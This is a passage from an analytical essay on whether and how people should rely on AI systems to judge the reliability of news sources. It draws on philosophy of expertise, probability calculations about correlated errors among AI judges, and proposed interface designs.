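The way the chatbot helps may affect users' accuracy. Guiding questions, such as asking users to think about sources, correlated with lower accuracy on fake items during the conversation (−0.18) and higher accuracy afterwards (0.29). These correlations seem to come from only 48 observations, and the researchers tested many conversational strategies, so the pattern could be chance. It does fit other research that Berger and colleagues cite, in which AI harmed learning less, or even helped, when people first tried to solve a problem themselves. The lessons in lateral reading that worked best also had students check sites themselves before seeing how a researcher did it.

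## Arguments about delegating trust to AI

Experiments can show that people check an AI system's answers too rarely or overrule it too often. Deciding how much people should rely on it also requires an argument about when anyone should believe what they cannot check. Philosophers made such arguments long before chatbots existed, mostly about doctors, scientists and expert witnesses.

### Believing what one cannot check

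*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) begins with things Hardwig believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. Epistemic dependence is this reliance on others for beliefs that one cannot check oneself. Hardwig argues that it can be rational, because if B has good reasons to think that A has good reasons to believe something, then B has a good reason to believe it too. B's reasons are about A, for instance that A has carried out a long and careful inquiry.

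Hardwig argues that thinking for oneself is sometimes irrational, because a person who always did so would have cruder and less reliable beliefs. In his view, a patient whose doctors disagree should not read up on the illness and then make their own diagnosis. Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how the team arrived at a given number in it.

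Two of Hardwig's qualifications matter for AI. First, a chain of appeals to authority has to end with someone who has the evidence. When a chatbot calls a site unreliable and cites a newspaper's investigation of its owner, the chain ends with the reporters. When it rates the site from memory, nobody can trace any chain there may be. Second, a layperson may refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is giving in to pressure from colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test the argument itself.

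Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* describes a kind of trust, in objects as well as people, that means relying on something without stopping to ask whether it will work. Climbers, for example, practise falling until they stop thinking about the rope and can focus on the climb. Someone who trusts Google in this way lets the order of the search results direct their attention almost as if it were part of their own mind. Nobody could get through a day while questioning everything, but people who trust in this way accept conclusions without seeing the reasons for them. In the New Statesman (2021), Nguyen calls such open channels into the mind "enormously efficient – and dangerous".

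Nguyen adds that a climber deciding whether to trust an old rope should consider that rope's history, regardless of what its maker intended. A chatbot's history is a poorer guide, because the company can replace the model overnight without changing the name. Someone who stopped questioning the chatbot after a year of good answers would probably not start again when the model changes.

### Goldman's five tests, applied to an AI judge

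Hardwig says little about how a layperson should find the right expert. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other, without becoming an expert too. He lists five kinds of evidence:

1. the arguments that the experts give
2. agreement from other experts
3. appraisals by people who assess experts, including formal credentials
4. the experts' interests and biases
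5. their past track records

An expert's arguments are hard for a novice to judge, because most of their premises are what Goldman calls esoteric: the novice cannot tell whether they are true. The novice can still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other never does. Speed and smoothness are weaker signs, since a well-coached witness has both. Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people pay for it. A chatbot writes polished prose whether its verdict is right or wrong, so polish is a very weak sign of reliability. It may even mislead, as *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) links showing a model's step-by-step reasoning to users seeing the model as superior and deferring to it.

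But novices can check arguments about sources more easily than arguments about physics or medicine, because they can confirm many of the important facts as soon as somebody points to them. Although few readers can assess a cancer trial, almost anyone can open a page showing that a public relations firm runs a supposedly neutral institute.

**Agreement** counts only as far as the people who agree are independent. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule. Let X and Y be two experts who both endorse a claim. Then

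odds that the claim is true = prior odds × P(X endorses it if true) / P(X endorses it if false) × P(Y joins X if true) / P(Y joins X if false).

Suppose a claim has even prior odds and X is right 80% of the time. X's endorsement multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the claim is now 80% likely. If Y is equally accurate and independent of X, Y's endorsement raises the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%. If Y is a disciple who repeats whatever X says, Y's endorsement multiplies the odds by 1, and the probability stays at 80% however many disciples there are. A follower who copies X only 40% of the time also adds nothing if he is as likely to copy X when X is wrong as when X is right.

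A language model that learned about outlets partly from professional ratings may just repeat those ratings. When its rating of a famous site matches NewsGuard's, a reader who already knows NewsGuard's score learns little. The match is evidence only to the extent that the model used something the raters did not, or would have caught a mistake if they had made one.

Appraisals of AI judges take the form of benchmarks and audits. Goldman treats a credential as a kind of agreement, because the people who award it certify that the holder has mastered what they themselves accept. Benchmarks that use professional ratings as the answer key measure agreement even more directly, so this test partly repeats the test of agreement. An audit can also go out of date sooner than a medical degree, because it covers only one version of a product, whereas a doctor will still have the training next year.

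An expert's interests can distort their judgment even when they don't lie. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An AI system has no fees to earn, but the company that trains it does. If that company pays some publishers for their articles and competes with others for readers, its model's ratings of both deserve extra scrutiny. Ownership is easy to find out, but a bias shared by a whole field is much harder for a novice to detect, because each further expert they consult seems to confirm what the first one said.

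**Track records** may be the best evidence of all, in Goldman's view. Novices who cannot judge an expert's current answers can still check some past ones, because some questions become easy with time. It takes an astronomer to say now whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day can see whether it happens.

On this test, an AI judge could do better than any human expert, because researchers can ask it thousands of questions and repeat them after every update, which would be impractical with a person. But verdicts about sources can seldom be checked as clearly as eclipse predictions, and a user's own experience is weak evidence. Someone who checks 20 verdicts and finds every one correct can be confident only that the system is right more than about 86% of the time. Novices therefore need someone else to keep and publish the record, and they have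 to depend on that party too.

### Why delegation can be reasonable

People already let others judge sources for them. Editors choose which reports to print, search engines rank pages, and rating firms sell advertisers lists of sites to avoid. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that most of what individuals know reaches them through institutions such as schools and textbooks, and that they trust this chain of transmission without being able to check it. Someone who refuses to use an AI judge will usually rely on one of these intermediaries instead, so it is more useful to compare the AI with whatever they would otherwise rely on.

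The main argument for deferring to AI is accuracy. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) describes a view he calls AI preemptionism, which holds that if a system reliably outperforms a person in some field, the person should replace their own reasons with its verdict, because mixing in their own opinion could make the result worse. Lange rejects this in favour of a "total evidence" view, in which people treat the verdict as a strong reason and weigh it with their others.

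On a yes-or-no question, the two views often lead to the same answer. Suppose again that a person is right 70% of the time and an AI 90% of the time, with independent errors and even prior odds. The probability that they are right when they agree is about 95% (odds of 9 × 2.33), and the probability that the AI is right when they disagree is about 79% (odds of 9 ÷ 2.33). A person who weighs both opinions still sides with the AI every time, but is much less sure after a disagreement. A preemptionist would be 90% sure in both cases and would have no reason to look harder at one than the other. The person's own opinion is therefore useful mainly for showing when to investigate.

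Lange also says people should not defer to a system when the question is outside the field in which it has proved itself, when there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or when they know something the system plausibly did not consider. The last condition covers a resident who knows that the local paper's new owner fired its reporters last month, but not someone who merely dislikes the system's verdict.

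In the example, refusing the AI's verdicts would mean 20 fewer correct answers in every hundred questions. Delegation also saves time. A quick investigation by a professional fact-checker takes about two minutes, so checking 30 unfamiliar sources a day would take an hour. Few people will spend that long, so the realistic alternative for most sources is a glance at the page. An AI judge that is worse than a fact-checker can still be better than a glance. These arguments assume that the system is more reliable on the kind of question at hand, which an average over easy questions does not establish.

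### Plausible language in place of judgment

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, deny that language models judge anything. They describe a model as moving through a network of word fragments and choosing each step by probability, a process that does not separate true continuations from false ones. They argue that human judgment differs at seven points, including perception, experience, causal reasoning and the ability to notice one's own uncertainty. They use the term "epistemia" for a condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation and people feel they know something without having judged it.

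They argue that epistemia persists even when the answers are accurate. Search engines left readers to choose among documents, whereas a chatbot gives them one finished answer. They also distinguish epistemia from ordinary over-trust in a machine, because over-trust implies an adviser that could in principle deserve trust, and they do not think a language model can.

Reliabilism, which Goldman helped to develop, holds that whether a belief is justified depends on whether the process behind it usually produces true beliefs. A person who reads a thermometer has a justified belief about the temperature, even though the thermometer doesn't understand heat. By this standard, an AI that usually judges sources correctly is good enough, however it works internally. Hardwig's argument also weakens the objection that people accept AI answers passively. If laypeople can reasonably be passive in accepting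 what physicists tell them, then passivity alone doesn't make it wrong to accept a chatbot's answer.

The claim by Quattrociocchi and colleagues that language models cannot withhold judgment is also too strong. In Yang and Menczer's audit, the larger models declined to rate many obscure sites, and the refusals were informative. Quattrociocchi's article in Scientific American compares a chatbot to a doctor who has read millions of patient reports but never touched a body. That lack of direct experience matters more in medicine than in judging sources, since a fact-checker who looks up a site's owner is also reading what other people have written.

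The critics have a stronger case about how far a track record extends. A model that rates outlets by remembered reputation will be accurate only while those reputations are deserved. Reliabilists need to know the conditions under which a process is reliable, and how the process works is often the best clue.

*Beyond Epistemia* (2026) accepts that the danger is real but argues that it arises because models reproduce the visible form of finished reasoning, including definitions, counterarguments and qualifications, while the links from each claim back to documents and observations weaken or disappear. If that is the problem, a search agent whose citations support its claims would remove much of it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues, however, regard search as only a partial remedy that could make answers more persuasive without making anyone responsible for them. Sapienza University's *The illusion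 of judgement in Large Language Models*, a summary of the Loru experiments, adds that young people especially are delegating judgment itself to AI, though those experiments compared verdicts and did not measure delegation.

### When every judge makes the same mistake

Asking several judges is an old remedy for error. The Condorcet jury theorem, which *Bridging Dependence* (2026) calls a cornerstone of the theory of voting, says that a majority becomes more reliable as voters join, if each is right more often than not and they vote independently. Five independent judges who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority whenever at least three are right:

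10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.94.

If the five always err together, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as one judge. Real panels fall in between, and Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured where. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on four tasks, one of which was deciding whether evidence supports a claim. In their model, each judge's score on a case combines a factor that all judges share with one that is the judge's own. If ρ is the weight of the shared factor and p is each judge's accuracy, the error rate of an unlimited number of judges falls only to

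Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Between open models from different families, ρ averaged about 0.6.

| Panel of judges who are each right 80% of the time | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| One judge | 80% |
| Five, independent errors | 94% |
| Five, identical errors | 80% |
| Unlimited number, independent errors | 100% |
| Unlimited number, ρ = 0.6 | 86% |

For most of the pairs Li and Hai measured, the last figure would be between 82% and 96%. Asking one model the same question three times and taking the majority answer barely helped.

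*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) similarly found that nine AI judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, though fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *Odds Law* (2026) explains that a large enough majority still reaches the truth when judges' errors are correlated, as long as the shared factor never makes the typical judge more likely to be wrong than right. Adding judges doesn't fix errors on questions that mislead most of them at once, such as a hoax that copies the cues models have learned to rely on.

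Mixing different models may only partly reduce shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors than others did, which supports mixing. But more accurate models also shared more errors, so panels may become less varied as models improve. Li and Hai could not detect an effect of model family after adjusting for ability and task. Changing the type of system may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two systems that only choose from fixed options, and both kinds made mistakes in the same places.

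In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%, but the majority vote missed some of these because models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Some of that loss comes from giving weak models a vote.

People share errors too, as the Stanford students did when most of them preferred the wrong paediatric organisation, but AI could make this worse because so many people could rely on the same system. Suppose a million people each consult a judge about the same site, and every judge is right 80% of the time. If the judges are independent, about 200,000 people are misled and the other 800,000 can correct them. If everyone consults the same judge, the average number misled is still 200,000, but there is a 20%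 chance that all million are misled and nobody notices.

Human audit is the better reply, because auditors can examine evidence the models did not use. If a mistake affects 1% of verdicts, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one example. Auditors still have to recognise the mistake, so they need to investigate for themselves rather than rely on another model's summary.

### Who decides what counts as reliable

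Critics can read how many points NewsGuard chose to give each criterion, and object. A language model also gives some criteria more weight than others, but those weights come from its training data and its developer's instructions, which outsiders cannot read. One sentence in a prompt was enough to make the models in Yang and Menczer's audit favour either party's outlets. If a few companies supply the AI judge that most people use, their training choices would in effect decide which newspapers those people are told to trust. A government that wanted to discredit a newspaper would also find it easier to pressure those few companies than thousands of editors.

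Unquestioning trust makes this power hard to notice. The Prindle Institute's introduction to an interview with Nguyen says that such trust puts people at the mercy of large and increasingly powerful corporations. Lange makes a related point about entrenchment, which is that people can sometimes see that a human authority is biased, but a system that also selects what they read can hide material that would make them doubt the system.

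Defenders can reply that the power to decide which sources people trust is already concentrated. Google's ranking decides which pages most searchers see, and Facebook planned in 2018 to decide whose opinion of an outlet counted. An AI judge is in one way easier to supervise than an editor, because outsiders can submit the same 10,000 sites every month and publish any change in the ratings. If the company permits it, this testing is a good remedy for secrecy. It does less to limit the company's power, because an auditor who finds a bias cannot correct it. Competition helps only as far as the rival models differ, and it may let people avoid correction by choosing a judge that matches their politics.

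### Publishers who write for the machine

Brewer's point about demeanour applies to any sign of quality that a dishonest source can imitate. Suppose that half of all sites are honest, and that 90% of honest sites and 10% of dishonest ones list their editors' names. A site with such a list then has a 90% chance of being honest. If an AI judge rewards these lists, dishonest sites have a reason to add them. If half of the dishonest sites without a list add one, 55% of dishonest sites will have one, and the chance that a site with a list is honest falls to 62%. If they all add one, the list no longer helps to identify honest sites. A judge that serves hundreds of millions of people gives sites more reason to imitate signs of quality than any single reader could. In experiments, planted pages have already misled search agents when several of the pages seemed to agree.

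Sources can fake signs of trustworthiness to fool human readers as well as AI systems, but an AI system can at least change its criteria everywhere at once. It can also favour signs that are hard to fake, such as a ten-year record of corrections or reporting that independent newspapers have confirmed. Some imitation is even welcome, because a site that starts correcting its errors to get a higher rating does become more reliable.

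Keeping an AI's criteria for trustworthiness secret would slow down sources that imitate trustworthy ones. But it would also prevent publishers from contesting the criteria, and the remedy for concentrated power depends on their being able to do so. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the criteria that are hard to fake and keep the easily faked ones secret, though honest publishers would then sometimes lose points for reasons that nobody could tell them.

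### Newcomers and dissenters

A judge that relies on reputation cannot assess a source that has none, and may rate it low by default. Suppose that only 30% of new sites are reliable. A judge that rejects them all is right 70% of the time, which looks respectable in an evaluation, but it shuts out every reliable new site. The harm grows if low ratings reduce traffic, because the site then never gets the readers and links it needs to build a reputation.

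A judge that counts agreement will also rank dissenters below the consensus even when they are right. Goldman argues against simply counting how many people agree, because a small group whose members are reliable and independent of one another can outweigh a larger group that follows a few leaders. He adds that a field may fail to collect relevant evidence or see its importance if it excludes certain viewpoints. But most sources that contradict the experts are wrong, so a judge that favored dissent would do much worse than one that followed the consensus.

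The best reply is that an unknown reputation is different from a bad one. Nguyen, following the philosopher Katherine Hawley, distinguishes trust and distrust from a neutral state. An AI judge could report that a source is neutral, then examine the particular article instead of the publisher's past. AI may serve new publishers better than the present system does, because human raters rarely have time for a site with 500 readers, and a model can read all of its articles in minutes. The owner of a search engine would separately decide whether to show neutral sources or rank them as low as the bad ones, and should have to defend that decision.

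### Five designs for an AI judge

*A bare verdict*, such as a score beside a link, takes almost no time to read. It suits jobs in which nobody could read the reasons, like ordering a million search results or filtering spam. Evidence on over- and under-reliance also gives it some support, because people who chose when to overrule an AI did worse than they would have by always accepting its verdict. But readers can't tell from a bare verdict that the system has, for example, confused two organisations, so it makes sense only where someone publishes the system's error rates on that kind of question.

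*A verdict with evidence* lets a reader trace the judgment back to somebody who knows. Explanations did not consistently help people tell an AI's right verdicts from its wrong ones, and showing the AI's reasoning may only make people defer to it more. A checkable fact with a link, such as the name of the site's owner, is more useful than a paragraph of argument. Quattrociocchi and colleagues propose that systems should also disclose what they did not do, for example that they checked no sources. A reader who learns that a rating came from the system's memory knows to be careful if the site has recently changed.

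van der Sluis (2026), in *From Validity to Inter-Subjectivity*, would drop the verdict and have search engines show signs of reliability, such as whether independent sources converge and how consistently they acknowledge uncertainty. This leaves more of the decision to the reader and less power with the company. Its weakness is that convergence is cheap to fake, so the system would have to trace where each page got its information.

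An AI guide that teaches checking would prompt the reader to look up a source's owner and then comment on what the reader found. This protects skills that people may lose when a machine does the work, and leaves them better prepared when the machine is wrong or unavailable. Lange counts this among the advantages of having people weigh AI verdicts themselves. However, this approach takes readers more time, and short lessons in checking have produced small gains. It suits classrooms and newsrooms much better than casual reading on a phone.

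Showing readers the verdicts of *several competing judges* warns them when the judges differ. Agreement among similar models is weak evidence that they are right, but if two of them give opposite verdicts, at least one must be wrong. The size of the majority also matters. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) calculates that 14 independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time have a correct majority 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when they split 8 to 6. An interface that reports "most models agree" hides this difference. The 84.5% figure applies to any two-vote margin, including 2 to 0, and correlated errors would lower it. The design works best if every reader sees the same judges, since readers who pick their own tend to pick one that matches their politics.

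*Public appeal* lets publishers and readers challenge a rating and see the answer. It can be added to any of the other designs and is the only one of the five that gives a wrongly rated newcomer a way to object. Appeals would miss most errors, though. If a system rated 5.6 million sites, as Google's knowledge-based method did, and got 5% of them wrong, it would make 280,000 mistakes. Many of the owners would never learn of the rating, and reviewing each mistake for an hour would take about 140 working years. Well-funded publishers would also appeal more often and more skilfully than small ones. Random audits would have to find the errors that nobody contests. Whoever decides an appeal needs evidence that the model did not use, because asking the same model again would usually produce the same verdict.
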